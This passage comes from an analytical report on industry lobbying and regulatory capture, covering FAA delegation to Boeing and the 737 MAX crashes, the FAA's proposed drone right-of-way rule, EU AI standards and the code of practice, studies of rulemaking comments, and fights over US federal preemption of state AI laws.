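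Industry did not get everything it wanted. Peggy Gilligan, then the FAA's head of safety, recalled lobbyists suggesting that companies have a say in individual FAA employees' performance reviews. Congress instead created a panel that included industry representatives to help assess the agency's "performance incentive policies" where these do not conflict with the public interest.

The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the drone deadline or the AI Act's postponement, because reporters could compare successive drafts. An early draft, which a House aide sent to lobbyists, required the FAA to measure its own performance. A draft from a month later added the industry-dominated committee. The final law repeated the phrase "full utilization" from the 2012 report. In the Senate, Boeing lobbyists pressed the office of Maria Cantwell, who represents the state where Boeing builds the MAX.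 Cantwell proposed an amendment giving companies the right to approve anything of "low and medium risk", and it passed without debate.

FAA staff objected. Brian Morris, a safety official, wrote in 2015 that Congress was asking the agency to "wait till we find a hazard before removing delegation". The union representing FAA inspectors warned that in practice this would mean waiting until people had died. A spokesman for the House committee later said that members had considered such concerns and disagreed with that reading of the text. Federal agencies may not lobby Congress, so the FAA could offer only comments and technical advice, while Boeing's lobbyists regularly visited Cantwell's office.

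Several people involved had worked for both the FAA and AIA. Marion Blakey led the FAA when it created the ODA system and left in 2007 to head AIA, which lobbied to expand it. Daniel Elwell went from the FAA to AIA and returned in 2017, becoming the FAA's acting head the next year. These moves do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but Bahrami's case is the most troubling. He helped write the recommendations as a regulator, joined AIA in 2013 and told Congress that year that the FAA should delegate more. In 2017 he returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety, running the office that had to supervise the wider delegation he had lobbied for.

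### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

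The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one during each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had used a safer version on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and pushed the nose down only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing therefore let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. On the day managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did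 not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the redesigned system failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion.

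The FAA also did not see the result of a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. At least four of its designees knew of the result, but no rule required them to report it.

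Boeing denies hiding the system. It told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the revised MCAS on test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. Both accounts can be true, since officials may hear about a system several times without learning how it can fail.

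On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX in Indonesia. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, a crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor and found that pilots who had not been told about MCAS might mistake it for another system.

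On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### What the dates rule out

| Date | Delegation | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | FAA creates the ODA system | |
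| February 2012 | Congress orders a review of certification | Development under way |
| 2013 | FAA delegates 28 of 87 certification plans | |
| March 2016 | | Boeing expands MCAS |
| November 2016 | Delegated plans reach 79 of 91 | |
| March 2017 | | FAA certifies the MAX 8 |
| July 2017 | FAA reorganises its certification service | |
| 5 October 2018 | Reauthorization Act becomes law | |
| 29 October 2018 | | Lion Air crash |
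| 10 March 2019 | | Ethiopian Airlines crash |

The FAA approved the MAX 19 months before the 2018 law, so the law cannot have caused the approval. The New York Times states this too, although its headline suggests a link between the law and the crashes. The law may still make a similar failure more likely in future.

The 2012 law came early enough to affect the MAX's certification, but it mainly ordered a review. The FAA made many of the resulting changes in its July 2017 reorganisation, four months after certifying the MAX. The law may have encouraged officials to delegate more before then, but this is harder to show than the effect of a specific rule.

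The 2005 rule is a better candidate. It let Boeing choose its designees and put managers between them and the FAA. But it did not require the agency to delegate almost 90 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which FAA officials decided to do as the project went on. They at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017.

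Understaffing and a tight schedule probably explain much of this. The Seattle Times reported that FAA managers pressured the agency's own safety engineers in 2015 while Boeing hurried to catch up with Airbus (*Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, The Pulitzer Prizes, 2020). Government auditors warned in 2011 that the FAA's method of choosing where to focus tended to classify projects as low-risk despite signs to the contrary. In 2015 they found that the agency did not know whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough staff.

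Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid scrutiny. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". A designee approved the plan. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the designees who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

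The Joint Authorities Technical Review argued that if the FAA's own engineers had known the details, they would probably have required a special paper on this use of the stabilizer, which would have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the MAX, but none on MCAS. However, government engineers depend on what a manufacturer tells them, and the FAA's own guidance contained the unrealistic four-second assumption. Less delegation would not have been enough unless Boeing had also disclosed more. Still, delegation made the failure harder to excuse, because some of the people who knew about the test were supposed to be acting for the FAA.

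The House report's main facts about MCAS come from Boeing's documents and agree with those of other investigators. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, had praised the 2018 changes for helping manufacturers sell new products sooner. An FAA draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

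### The case for keeping delegation

Defenders of delegation cite the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and Elwell put the number of flights over about ten years at 90 million. The FAA used designees throughout, so delegation is clearly compatible with very safe flying. But the death count excludes both MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated the aircraft. The safety record also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and most airliners then in service were designed before the ODA system existed. The 787 and the MAX, two Boeing models developed under that system, were grounded over safety problems, although the House committee cautions against blaming ODA for all of those problems.

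The practical argument for delegation is stronger. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the National Transportation Safety Board who became a lobbyist, told Claims Journal that doing without designees was "simply infeasible". Even if Boeing's 1,500 designees spent only a tenth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 150 full-time staff, more than three times the number in the office that oversaw the company. The government would have to recruit many of them from manufacturers, and their knowledge of particular designs would soon go out of date. Canada and Europe also rely on delegation.

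This is an argument for having designees, but not for letting the manufacturer choose them or making it hard to revoke their powers. The inspectors' union drew a similar distinction when it told Congress in 2013 that the FAA should not keep delegating without enough inspectors to supervise the work.

### What Congress reversed, and what Boeing got back

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of an ODA unit at a maker of large aircraft, which reverses a central feature of the 2005 system. The Act prohibits company supervisors from interfering with designees' work. It also limits the full delegation that the 2018 law required by barring the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions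 about how pilots will react.

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how they may fail. This requirement addresses the MAX's problem more directly than a limit on delegation would. The Act also set the cockpit-alerting deadline that Congress lifted for Boeing in 2022.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation against designees, but that managers could still affect designees' pay and ranking for layoffs. A ban on interference is difficult to enforce when managers can apply pressure by giving smaller pay rises.

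The FAA separately withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. That power covered only the final approval of each finished aircraft, which Airways distinguishes from approving a design, though news reports often describe its withdrawal as taking away self-certification. The MAX design approved by 2018 included the dangerous version of MCAS, so a Boeing inspector checking an aircraft against that design would have passed it. Withdrawing the power was therefore a better response to the 787's production faults than to the MAX crashes.

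Boeing recovered this power in stages. The FAA renewed its ODA for three years from June 2025, even though a panel had blown out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found consistent production quality and comparable results from Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

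Alternating weeks let the FAA compare the company's judgement directly with its own, which it could not do in 2016. Boeing's workers could know in advance whose inspectors were coming, however, which weakens the comparison. The FAA argues that its staff can now spend more time finding problems earlier in production. Boeing also has a commercial interest in the change, which Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links to the company's plans to build and deliver more aircraft. The FAA is next due to decide whether to renew Boeing's whole ODA by June 2028.

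## Changing what a rule says

Delegation affects who applies a safety rule. Associations also lobby over the rule's wording, often before the public has seen a draft, and they don't always want the same wording. For example, pilots' associations and drone companies disagree over which aircraft must give way under the proposed Part 108 drone rule, and drone companies also disagree among themselves.

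### Where the wording can change

An association's earliest opportunity to influence a rule's content is usually an advisory committee. The FAA, for example, can set up an aviation rulemaking committee, in which companies, associations and other groups agree on recommendations and sometimes write draft clauses before the agency writes its own. Officials then have a worked-out proposal to start from. Groups that dislike it have to persuade the agency to abandon it, and their next formal chance to do so may come years later, in written comments.

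US courts limit how much an agency can change a rule in response to comments. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, because people cannot comment on something they could not foresee. An agency that wants to adopt a very different idea may have to propose it and take comments again. Commenters therefore have the best chance with changes that fit into the proposed text, such as an exception or a higher limit.

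Definitions and thresholds determine who a rule applies to, as with the EU's narrower definition of "safety component". The 2022 drone committee proposed thresholds based on kinetic energy, which depends on a drone's weight and speed. Its rules would have covered drones up to 800,000 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a 600-kilogram aircraft flying at 60 metres per second. The maker of a drone that would do more than pass briefly over people could declare that it met an industry standard, but a drone above 25,000 foot-pounds would also need an airworthiness certificate. A 25-kilogram drone flying at 52 metres per second falls just below that threshold. A small change in the threshold could therefore spare a manufacturer the certification process.

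Associations can also influence a rule later, through technical standards and codes of practice. These settle details that the law leaves open, such as how often a device may fail and how to test it. Few legislators follow this work, and an association that can spare engineers for it can influence it for years.

### The drone committee of 2022

Section 91.113 of the US aviation rules requires pilots to watch for and avoid other aircraft. Right of way depends largely on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. Small drones flying under the existing drone rule, Part 107, must always yield.

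A drone flying beyond its pilot's sight needs another way to detect aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out, and a drone can pick up the signal with a light receiver. To detect aircraft that don't broadcast, it needs something like radar, cameras or microphones, either on board or on the ground. Much of the argument about safety is also about whether drone operators should pay for these sensors or aircraft owners should pay for transmitters.

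The FAA created its committee on drone flights beyond visual line of sight in June 2021, after Congress told it to enable such flights as soon as possible. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the industry co-chairs were Sean Cassidy of Amazon's drone delivery business, Prime Air, and Eileen Lockhart, who represented Xcel Energy for most of her time on the committee.

The FAA BVLOS ARC's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022) recommended two changes to right-of-way rules for drones. Below 500 feet and away from airports, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. Within 100 feet of a structure, drones would have priority over all other aircraft. The committee did not want to require owners to buy transmitters, but it expected more of them to do so if the rule passed. At the time, 107,000 of about 220,000 active general aviation aircraft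 (private and business aircraft) had ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, so slightly more than half the fleet would have lost priority under the first change.

The committee argued that looking out of the window protects pilots less than they think. It multiplied a detection rate of about 70 percent for aircraft within the pilot's view by the 25 percent of surrounding airspace visible from a typical cockpit, and concluded that pilots detect and avoid only 17.5 percent of intruders. In doing so, it treated intruders as equally likely to come from any direction. A fast aeroplane mostly meets a slow drone from the front, where the pilot can see best, so 17.5 percent is probably too low for that case. But the committee also cited an experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in which pilots spotted a small drone in only 12 of 40 possible encounters, including half of those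 with a moving drone and three of the 22 with a stationary one.

This evidence supports giving drones electronic means of detection, but it is a poor reason to make pilots yield to drones, since pilots cannot give way to a drone they cannot see. The committee also believed that few crewed aircraft fly so low. It expected drones to replace dangerous crewed work, such as spraying crops and inspecting power lines, and so save more lives than collisions would take. That saving could justify a small added risk to other pilots, but the committee did not estimate the lives saved or lost for the flights in question. Its main collision study concerned airspace up to 10,000 feet and encounters between aircraft on instrument and visual flights.

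Forty-four members of the FAA's rulemaking committee on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (the BVLOS ARC) concurred with its report, 20 concurred with comments, 10 dissented, and 12 abstained or returned no ballot. The dissenters listed by JD Supra include the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the Air Line Pilots Association, the helicopter operators' association, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association and the Aerospace Industries Association. Three civil liberties groups also dissented. One, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained in the committee's *Appendix F Combined Voting Ballots* (2022) that the report had left out the group's policy recommendations.

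AOPA complained that the committee had published the report without the dissents. AUVSI (2022) praised the same process as "transparent and deliberative". The 64-to-ten margin partly reflects whom the FAA had appointed to the committee. Most of the main associations for people who fly or build crewed aircraft were among the ten.

### From recommendation to proposal

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a similar clause. Drones flying under Part 108 would have the right of way over all crewed aircraft except those that are broadcasting their position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in Class B or C airspace (the controlled airspace around busier airports), or flying over the most densely populated areas.

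An aircraft could broadcast through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative that the FAA calls an electronic conspicuity device, which can be portable and cheaper. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost.

The table compares the committee's text and the FAA's with the demands that ten crewed-aviation groups made in AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025).

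| Situation | 2022 committee | FAA proposal of 2025 | Crewed-aviation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft broadcasts its position | Drone yields, except near structures | Drone yields | Drone yields |
| Crewed aircraft does not broadcast, at low altitude away from airports | Crewed aircraft yields | Crewed aircraft yields, except in Class B or C airspace and over the densest areas | Drone yields |
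| Either aircraft is close to a structure | Crewed aircraft yields | Crewed aircraft yields, according to AOPA | Drone yields |
| Drone must be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast | No | Only in Class B or C airspace and over the densest areas | Everywhere |

The FAA accepted the committee's central idea but narrowed it where aircraft or people are most concentrated. This often happens when an agency starts from a committee's text. The dissenters can point to real concessions, but the argument is now about exceptions to a principle they rejected.

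### Pilots against drone companies

AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 pilots and aircraft owners, objected mainly to basing the right of way on equipment. Many drones can stop in mid-air or change direction abruptly, while a balloon can do neither. AOPA also cited a 2017 Embry-Riddle study of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case modelled, the pilot had less than a 50 percent chance of seeing a small drone, and for hobbyist-sized drones the chance was well under 10 percent. The drone committee had used similar findings to argue for changing the rules, but AOPA used them to argue that a pilot who loses the right of way has no practical way to yield.

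AOPA has the stronger argument. Both sides agree that pilots can seldom see small drones, so a collision is less likely if the drone has to avoid the aircraft. The drone companies' best reply is that a duty to detect every aircraft may add enough cost and weight to keep small drones on the ground, and their benefits would then be lost.

The two sides also disagree about how many crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet. AOPA calls the idea of nearly empty low airspace a "false narrative". It cites emergency flights, crop spraying, infrastructure inspection, seaplanes and backcountry flying, but gives no count. A survey of low-level traffic that included aircraft without transmitters would do more to settle the dispute than more comments would.

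Some of AOPA's arguments have more to do with who should pay than with collisions. It wrote that the FAA should give priority to groups that pay into the Aviation Trust Fund, which drone operators do not, and that newcomers should bear the cost of fitting in. This complaint is understandable, since aircraft owners have paid for several earlier equipment requirements, but a regulator should weigh it separately from the evidence on safety.

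The joint statement is stricter than AOPA's separate comments. It says crewed aircraft "must always maintain right of way", including near structures, while AOPA's comments allow a few exceptions close to the ground, such as for a drone hovering during an inspection. An official who read only the joint statement would miss this possible compromise. The ten groups were also willing to see a supplementary proposal, which would have given the FAA more legal room to change the clause but delayed the rule further.

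The FAA reported that more than half of the approximately 3,100 comments discussed the right of way in some form, though that figure does not show how many opposed the clause. Many commenters saw practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield, and others thought that different rules in different places would confuse pilots. On the other side, many supported wider use of position broadcasts, and some wanted to require them at low altitude.

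### What the FAA asked the second time

On 6 January 2026, the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations. Three weeks later it reopened the comment period with seven questions about devices that make crewed aircraft electronically visible. It asked which devices exist, how soon others could reach the market, what standard they should meet and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. It did not ask whether crewed aircraft should have to yield to drones, and it said it would not consider comments unrelated to the questions.

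The FAA's questions have an innocent explanation, since the agency already had well over a thousand comments on the principle and lacked facts about the devices. Still, the questions made one solution easier to support than another. An association that wanted all drones to detect all aircraft could repeat its position, but the FAA had not asked for evidence on it. The agency had also described opponents of new equipment on crewed aircraft as a "smaller subset" who offered no answer to the practical problems.

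The drone industry's answers were divided. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that the Small UAV Coalition wanted crewed aircraft below 500 feet to keep priority only if they carried a transmitter. The Commercial Drone Alliance wanted to require a transmitter on all such aircraft, with drones still yielding to those that broadcast. AUVSI argued for a single technical baseline based on ADS-B.

Amazon and Wing, the two best-known drone delivery companies, disagreed about sensors. Amazon argued that every Part 108 drone needs to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, since transmitters fail and people make mistakes. Wing, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, replied that such requirements for busy airspace and certain densely populated areas "are not supported by evidence" and would add weight and cost, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*.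 Amazon already flies with such a system, and its position may well reflect that experience, but the requirement would also cost its competitors more. Ambrose notes that large operators already using such technology tended to support the requirement.

Crewed aviation was also partly divided. NBAA, the business aviation association, wanted every aircraft to share its location, which would let drones avoid all of them and make new right-of-way rules unnecessary. Many business jets already carry the equipment to do this, but balloonists and paraglider pilots replied that they often cannot carry it.

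The final rule was still unpublished in early December 2026. Ambrose expected it to confirm that crewed aircraft have right of way, at least in shared low-altitude airspace, and to require some form of electronic conspicuity for drones. If she is right, the pilots' groups will have reversed much of a recommendation on which they lost the vote by a wide margin in 2022.

### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

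The drone dispute took place largely on a public docket, but the committee drafting many of the AI Act's technical standards meets in private. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up this committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. Companies that follow its standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the Commission has accepted the standards and published references to them.

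Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The count is useful for judging access, but it is weak evidence of who wins arguments. Consultants may have clients on either side, and an engineer from a company that sells testing services may want stricter standards than one from a company that has to pass the tests.

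CEN and CENELEC describe their work as open and based on consensus. Experts write the drafts, but national standards bodies, rather than individual companies, vote on them. EU law also requires the European bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses. These safeguards matter, but they don't provide funding for participants' time. A large company can assign an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a consumer group may have one person covering several committees. By the time the national bodies vote, the experts have usually settled hundreds of technical choices that few voters will want to reopen.

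Suppose a draft standard requires a hiring program's error rate to stay below a fixed limit for every group of applicants. Someone proposes that the provider should instead set and document a limit "appropriate to the intended purpose". The change may be sensible, because one number would not suit every job, but it also lets the provider choose its own limit. An outsider who sees only the published standard will not know that an earlier draft had a fixed limit, so tracing influence requires minutes and earlier drafts.

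### The drafts of the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is easier to study because the AI Office published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts chaired the process and wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment.

The first two drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination in the list of systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that developers of the most capable models have to assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has a process for identifying other risks, including those to fundamental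 rights, but discrimination did not return to the fixed list.

Technology companies and their associations had complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against the change to the risk list. The Act gave them some support, because one of its recitals mentions discrimination among the risks these models may pose. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the process for giving model developers separate workshops with the chairs.

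Industry may have obtained the shorter list, but the sequence of events is also consistent with other explanations. The chairs could have reasoned that discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, for instance to select job applicants, and that the Act's high-risk rules already cover this. A general complaint that a draft goes too far does not show that anyone asked for this particular deletion. A submission between December 2024 and March 2025 that proposed moving discrimination to an optional list would be better evidence, especially if the chairs then used the same reasons or words.

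Industry did not get everything it asked for. CCIA's European office criticised the external risk assessments in the third draft of the code as burdensome. The final code still requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Whether this counts as a defeat for the associations depends on how many developers use these exceptions.

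### Testing a clause for influence

To show that lobbying changed a rule, researchers should start with dated texts. For the drone clause, these are the committee's report of March 2022, the proposal of August 2025, the comments on it and, once it appears, the final rule. The request has to come before the change. An association that endorses a change already in the draft may only be trying to protect it, as when industry supported the fixed dates in the AI Act's postponement after both legislators had adopted them. The comparison should also include failed requests. If an association asks for 20 changes and gets two, reporting only those two makes it look much more influential than it was.

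Reused wording can strengthen the case for industry influence. The phrase "full utilization" in the 2018 aviation law was good evidence because it was unusual and came from a report that industry had helped write. The evidence from the drone clause is more mixed. The FAA BVLOS ARC and the FAA both proposed a new paragraph (h) for section 91.113, but (h) was simply the next free letter. The committee's draft began with a drone's duty to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, while the FAA's began with the drone's right of way and then listed exceptions. The FAA kept the idea but wrote its own text, so a computer search for shared phrases would probably miss the connection.

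It is also harder to credit a change to one group when others wanted it too. If the final drone rule promotes portable conspicuity devices, neither the drone companies nor the pilots can claim sole credit, since both supported them. A duty for drones to detect every aircraft would be stronger evidence of the pilots' influence, because AOPA wanted it and Wing opposed it. But Amazon also wanted it, so the duty alone would not show that pilots had defeated the drone industry.

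The hardest part is working out what the FAA would have done without the committee. Congress had ordered it to enable these flights. The agency thought requiring transmitters on all low-flying aircraft would be too expensive, and sensors that detect everything were heavy and costly for small drones. Changing the right of way was one of the few options left, and officials might have chosen it on their own. It would help to compare the FAA with a foreign regulator that faced the same problem without an industry-led committee, and to read the FAA's internal drafts from before March 2022, if any exist.

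The committee very probably influenced the FAA's proposal, because the agency adopted an unusual principle that the committee had developed in detail. The documents don't show that any single company or association was responsible. An Amazon employee co-chaired the committee, for example, but by 2026 Amazon was asking for stricter detection requirements than the committee had recommended.

Anyone repeating this exercise should also look for contacts outside the comment file. The FAA put memoranda of its January listening sessions on the docket, and OIRA publishes a log of its meetings. If a clause changes between the agency's submission to the White House and publication, and only one side met with OIRA during that time, the change is worth investigating. It doesn't prove that the meeting caused the change, because another agency may have demanded it.

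### What studies of comments have found

Researchers have applied similar comparisons to many rules at once. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different result in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. They found that business commenters influenced final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters.

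The last finding suggests that industries do best when unopposed, which would make the drone clause unusual, because well-organised aviation groups fought on both sides. But the study could detect only changes made after the proposal was published. If an industry has already obtained the clause it wants through an advisory committee, it won't ask for a change, and this kind of study will miss its influence.

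In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 to study what happens when an agency cites a comment in its explanation of a final rule. Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of these citations came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to prepare for lawsuits while keeping control of the policy.

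When an association tells its members that the agency cited its letter 30 times, it has therefore shown only that officials had to answer the letter. The remaining third of citations came with a change in the rule's text, though other commenters may have asked for the same change. Love's result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, because agencies can reject most business requests and still give businesses more than they give anyone else.

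Tran and colleagues summarise other large computational studies, which found at best a weak association between the requests in comments and the content of final rules. Mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly identical letters, also had little measurable effect. The number of letters is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome, and counts can be unreliable. Ambrose reports roughly 1.9 million comments on the drone proposal, while the FAA reports 3,100.

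So far, there is more evidence about what associations submit on AI than about what they achieve. Tran and colleagues studied 40 AI matters, all of which had led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments on these matters, they kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the extraction against 101 documents they had annotated by hand.

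Trade associations made heavier use of legal and government sources, which Tran and colleagues interpret as advocacy in the terms that agencies use. The associations seldom cited their own research. Across sources of every kind, 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55 percent of self-citations, and six of those 38 were trade associations or coalitions. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence would learn more by checking those few organisations than by discounting all industry comments.

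The study cannot show whether the requests worked. Many of the 40 matters have not resulted in a regulation, so they have no final text to compare with the requests. The researchers also did not examine how commenters used each legal citation, which may support a demand for stricter rules or for none.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, meaning that they affect which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Interviews can identify channels of influence that public comments would not reveal, but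 these interviews do not measure how much any channel changed a rule. Experts who already worried about industry may also have been more willing to take part.

Even a proven effect on the text would not establish capture because, as Carpenter points out, a rule may match an industry's wishes without being captured. Under the drone clause, drone companies would benefit from priority over aircraft that do not broadcast, but the public might benefit too if drones replaced enough dangerous helicopter flights. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss say that anyone alleging capture must set out what the public interest requires, show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. For the drone clause, the first step alone would require an estimate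 of how many lives drones would save and how many collisions the new right of way would cause, and neither the committee nor its opponents supplied one.

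## Lobbying over who makes AI rules in the United States

An association can ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI instead of arguing over the wording of a state's law. Large business and technology associations have asked for this since 2025 but had not obtained it by early December 2026. The Senate had removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Congress had passed no federal standard, and the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

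### Ceilings, floors and gaps

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject, even if it sets no national standards itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards, but some of the AI proposals contained none.

A federal standard can be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and one state gives them three. A ceiling would override the state's rule and give developers 15 days everywhere, while a floor would keep the three-day deadline for any developer under the state's jurisdiction. A floor guarantees a national minimum but not the single rulebook that companies want. It can also be hard to apply. If the state requires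 faster reports but exempts more companies, a court may have to decide which law protects people better.

Congress can also preempt state AI laws before federal rules take effect, which leaves a period with neither. A coalition asked for this sequence in January 2026 in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which supports a "limited period of federal preemption" while Congress develops a lasting framework. The signatories wanted quick relief from conflicting state laws. But companies that already have relief have less reason to help finish the framework, and the gap becomes permanent if legislators keep extending the period.

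### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in their place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing AI laws | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
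| March 2026 | White House framework | A single national standard | "Minimally burdensome" | A request to Congress |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year ceiling on laws about developing models | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Sponsors split it into several bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Ceiling in three areas, with no end date | Similar, with more for the largest developers | Under revision |
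| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Floor | More reporting and disclosure | Full text not yet published |

The 2025 moratorium began in the House. The Senate was considering the budget bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes measures unrelated to the budget. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, describes how Senator Ted Cruz tried to make it qualify. His first version mentioned federal broadband grants but would have bound every state, even those that declined the new money. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied enforcement more closely to the grants. The think tank believed the new text still put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, although the bill added only $500 million to it.

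Opponents of the ban focused on its lack of a federal standard. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, objected that Congress would replace state laws "with nothing" and warned that the ban would block lawsuits over fraud and wrongful death. The warning is doubtful because, according to the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, the ban exempted laws that apply to everyone. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) agrees that the ban offered "essentially nothing" in return.

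On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal but soon tried again to get a moratorium. In December S&P Global (2025) reported that he, President Trump and the US Chamber of Commerce supported imposing one through either the annual defence bill or an executive order. The defence bill passed without a moratorium.

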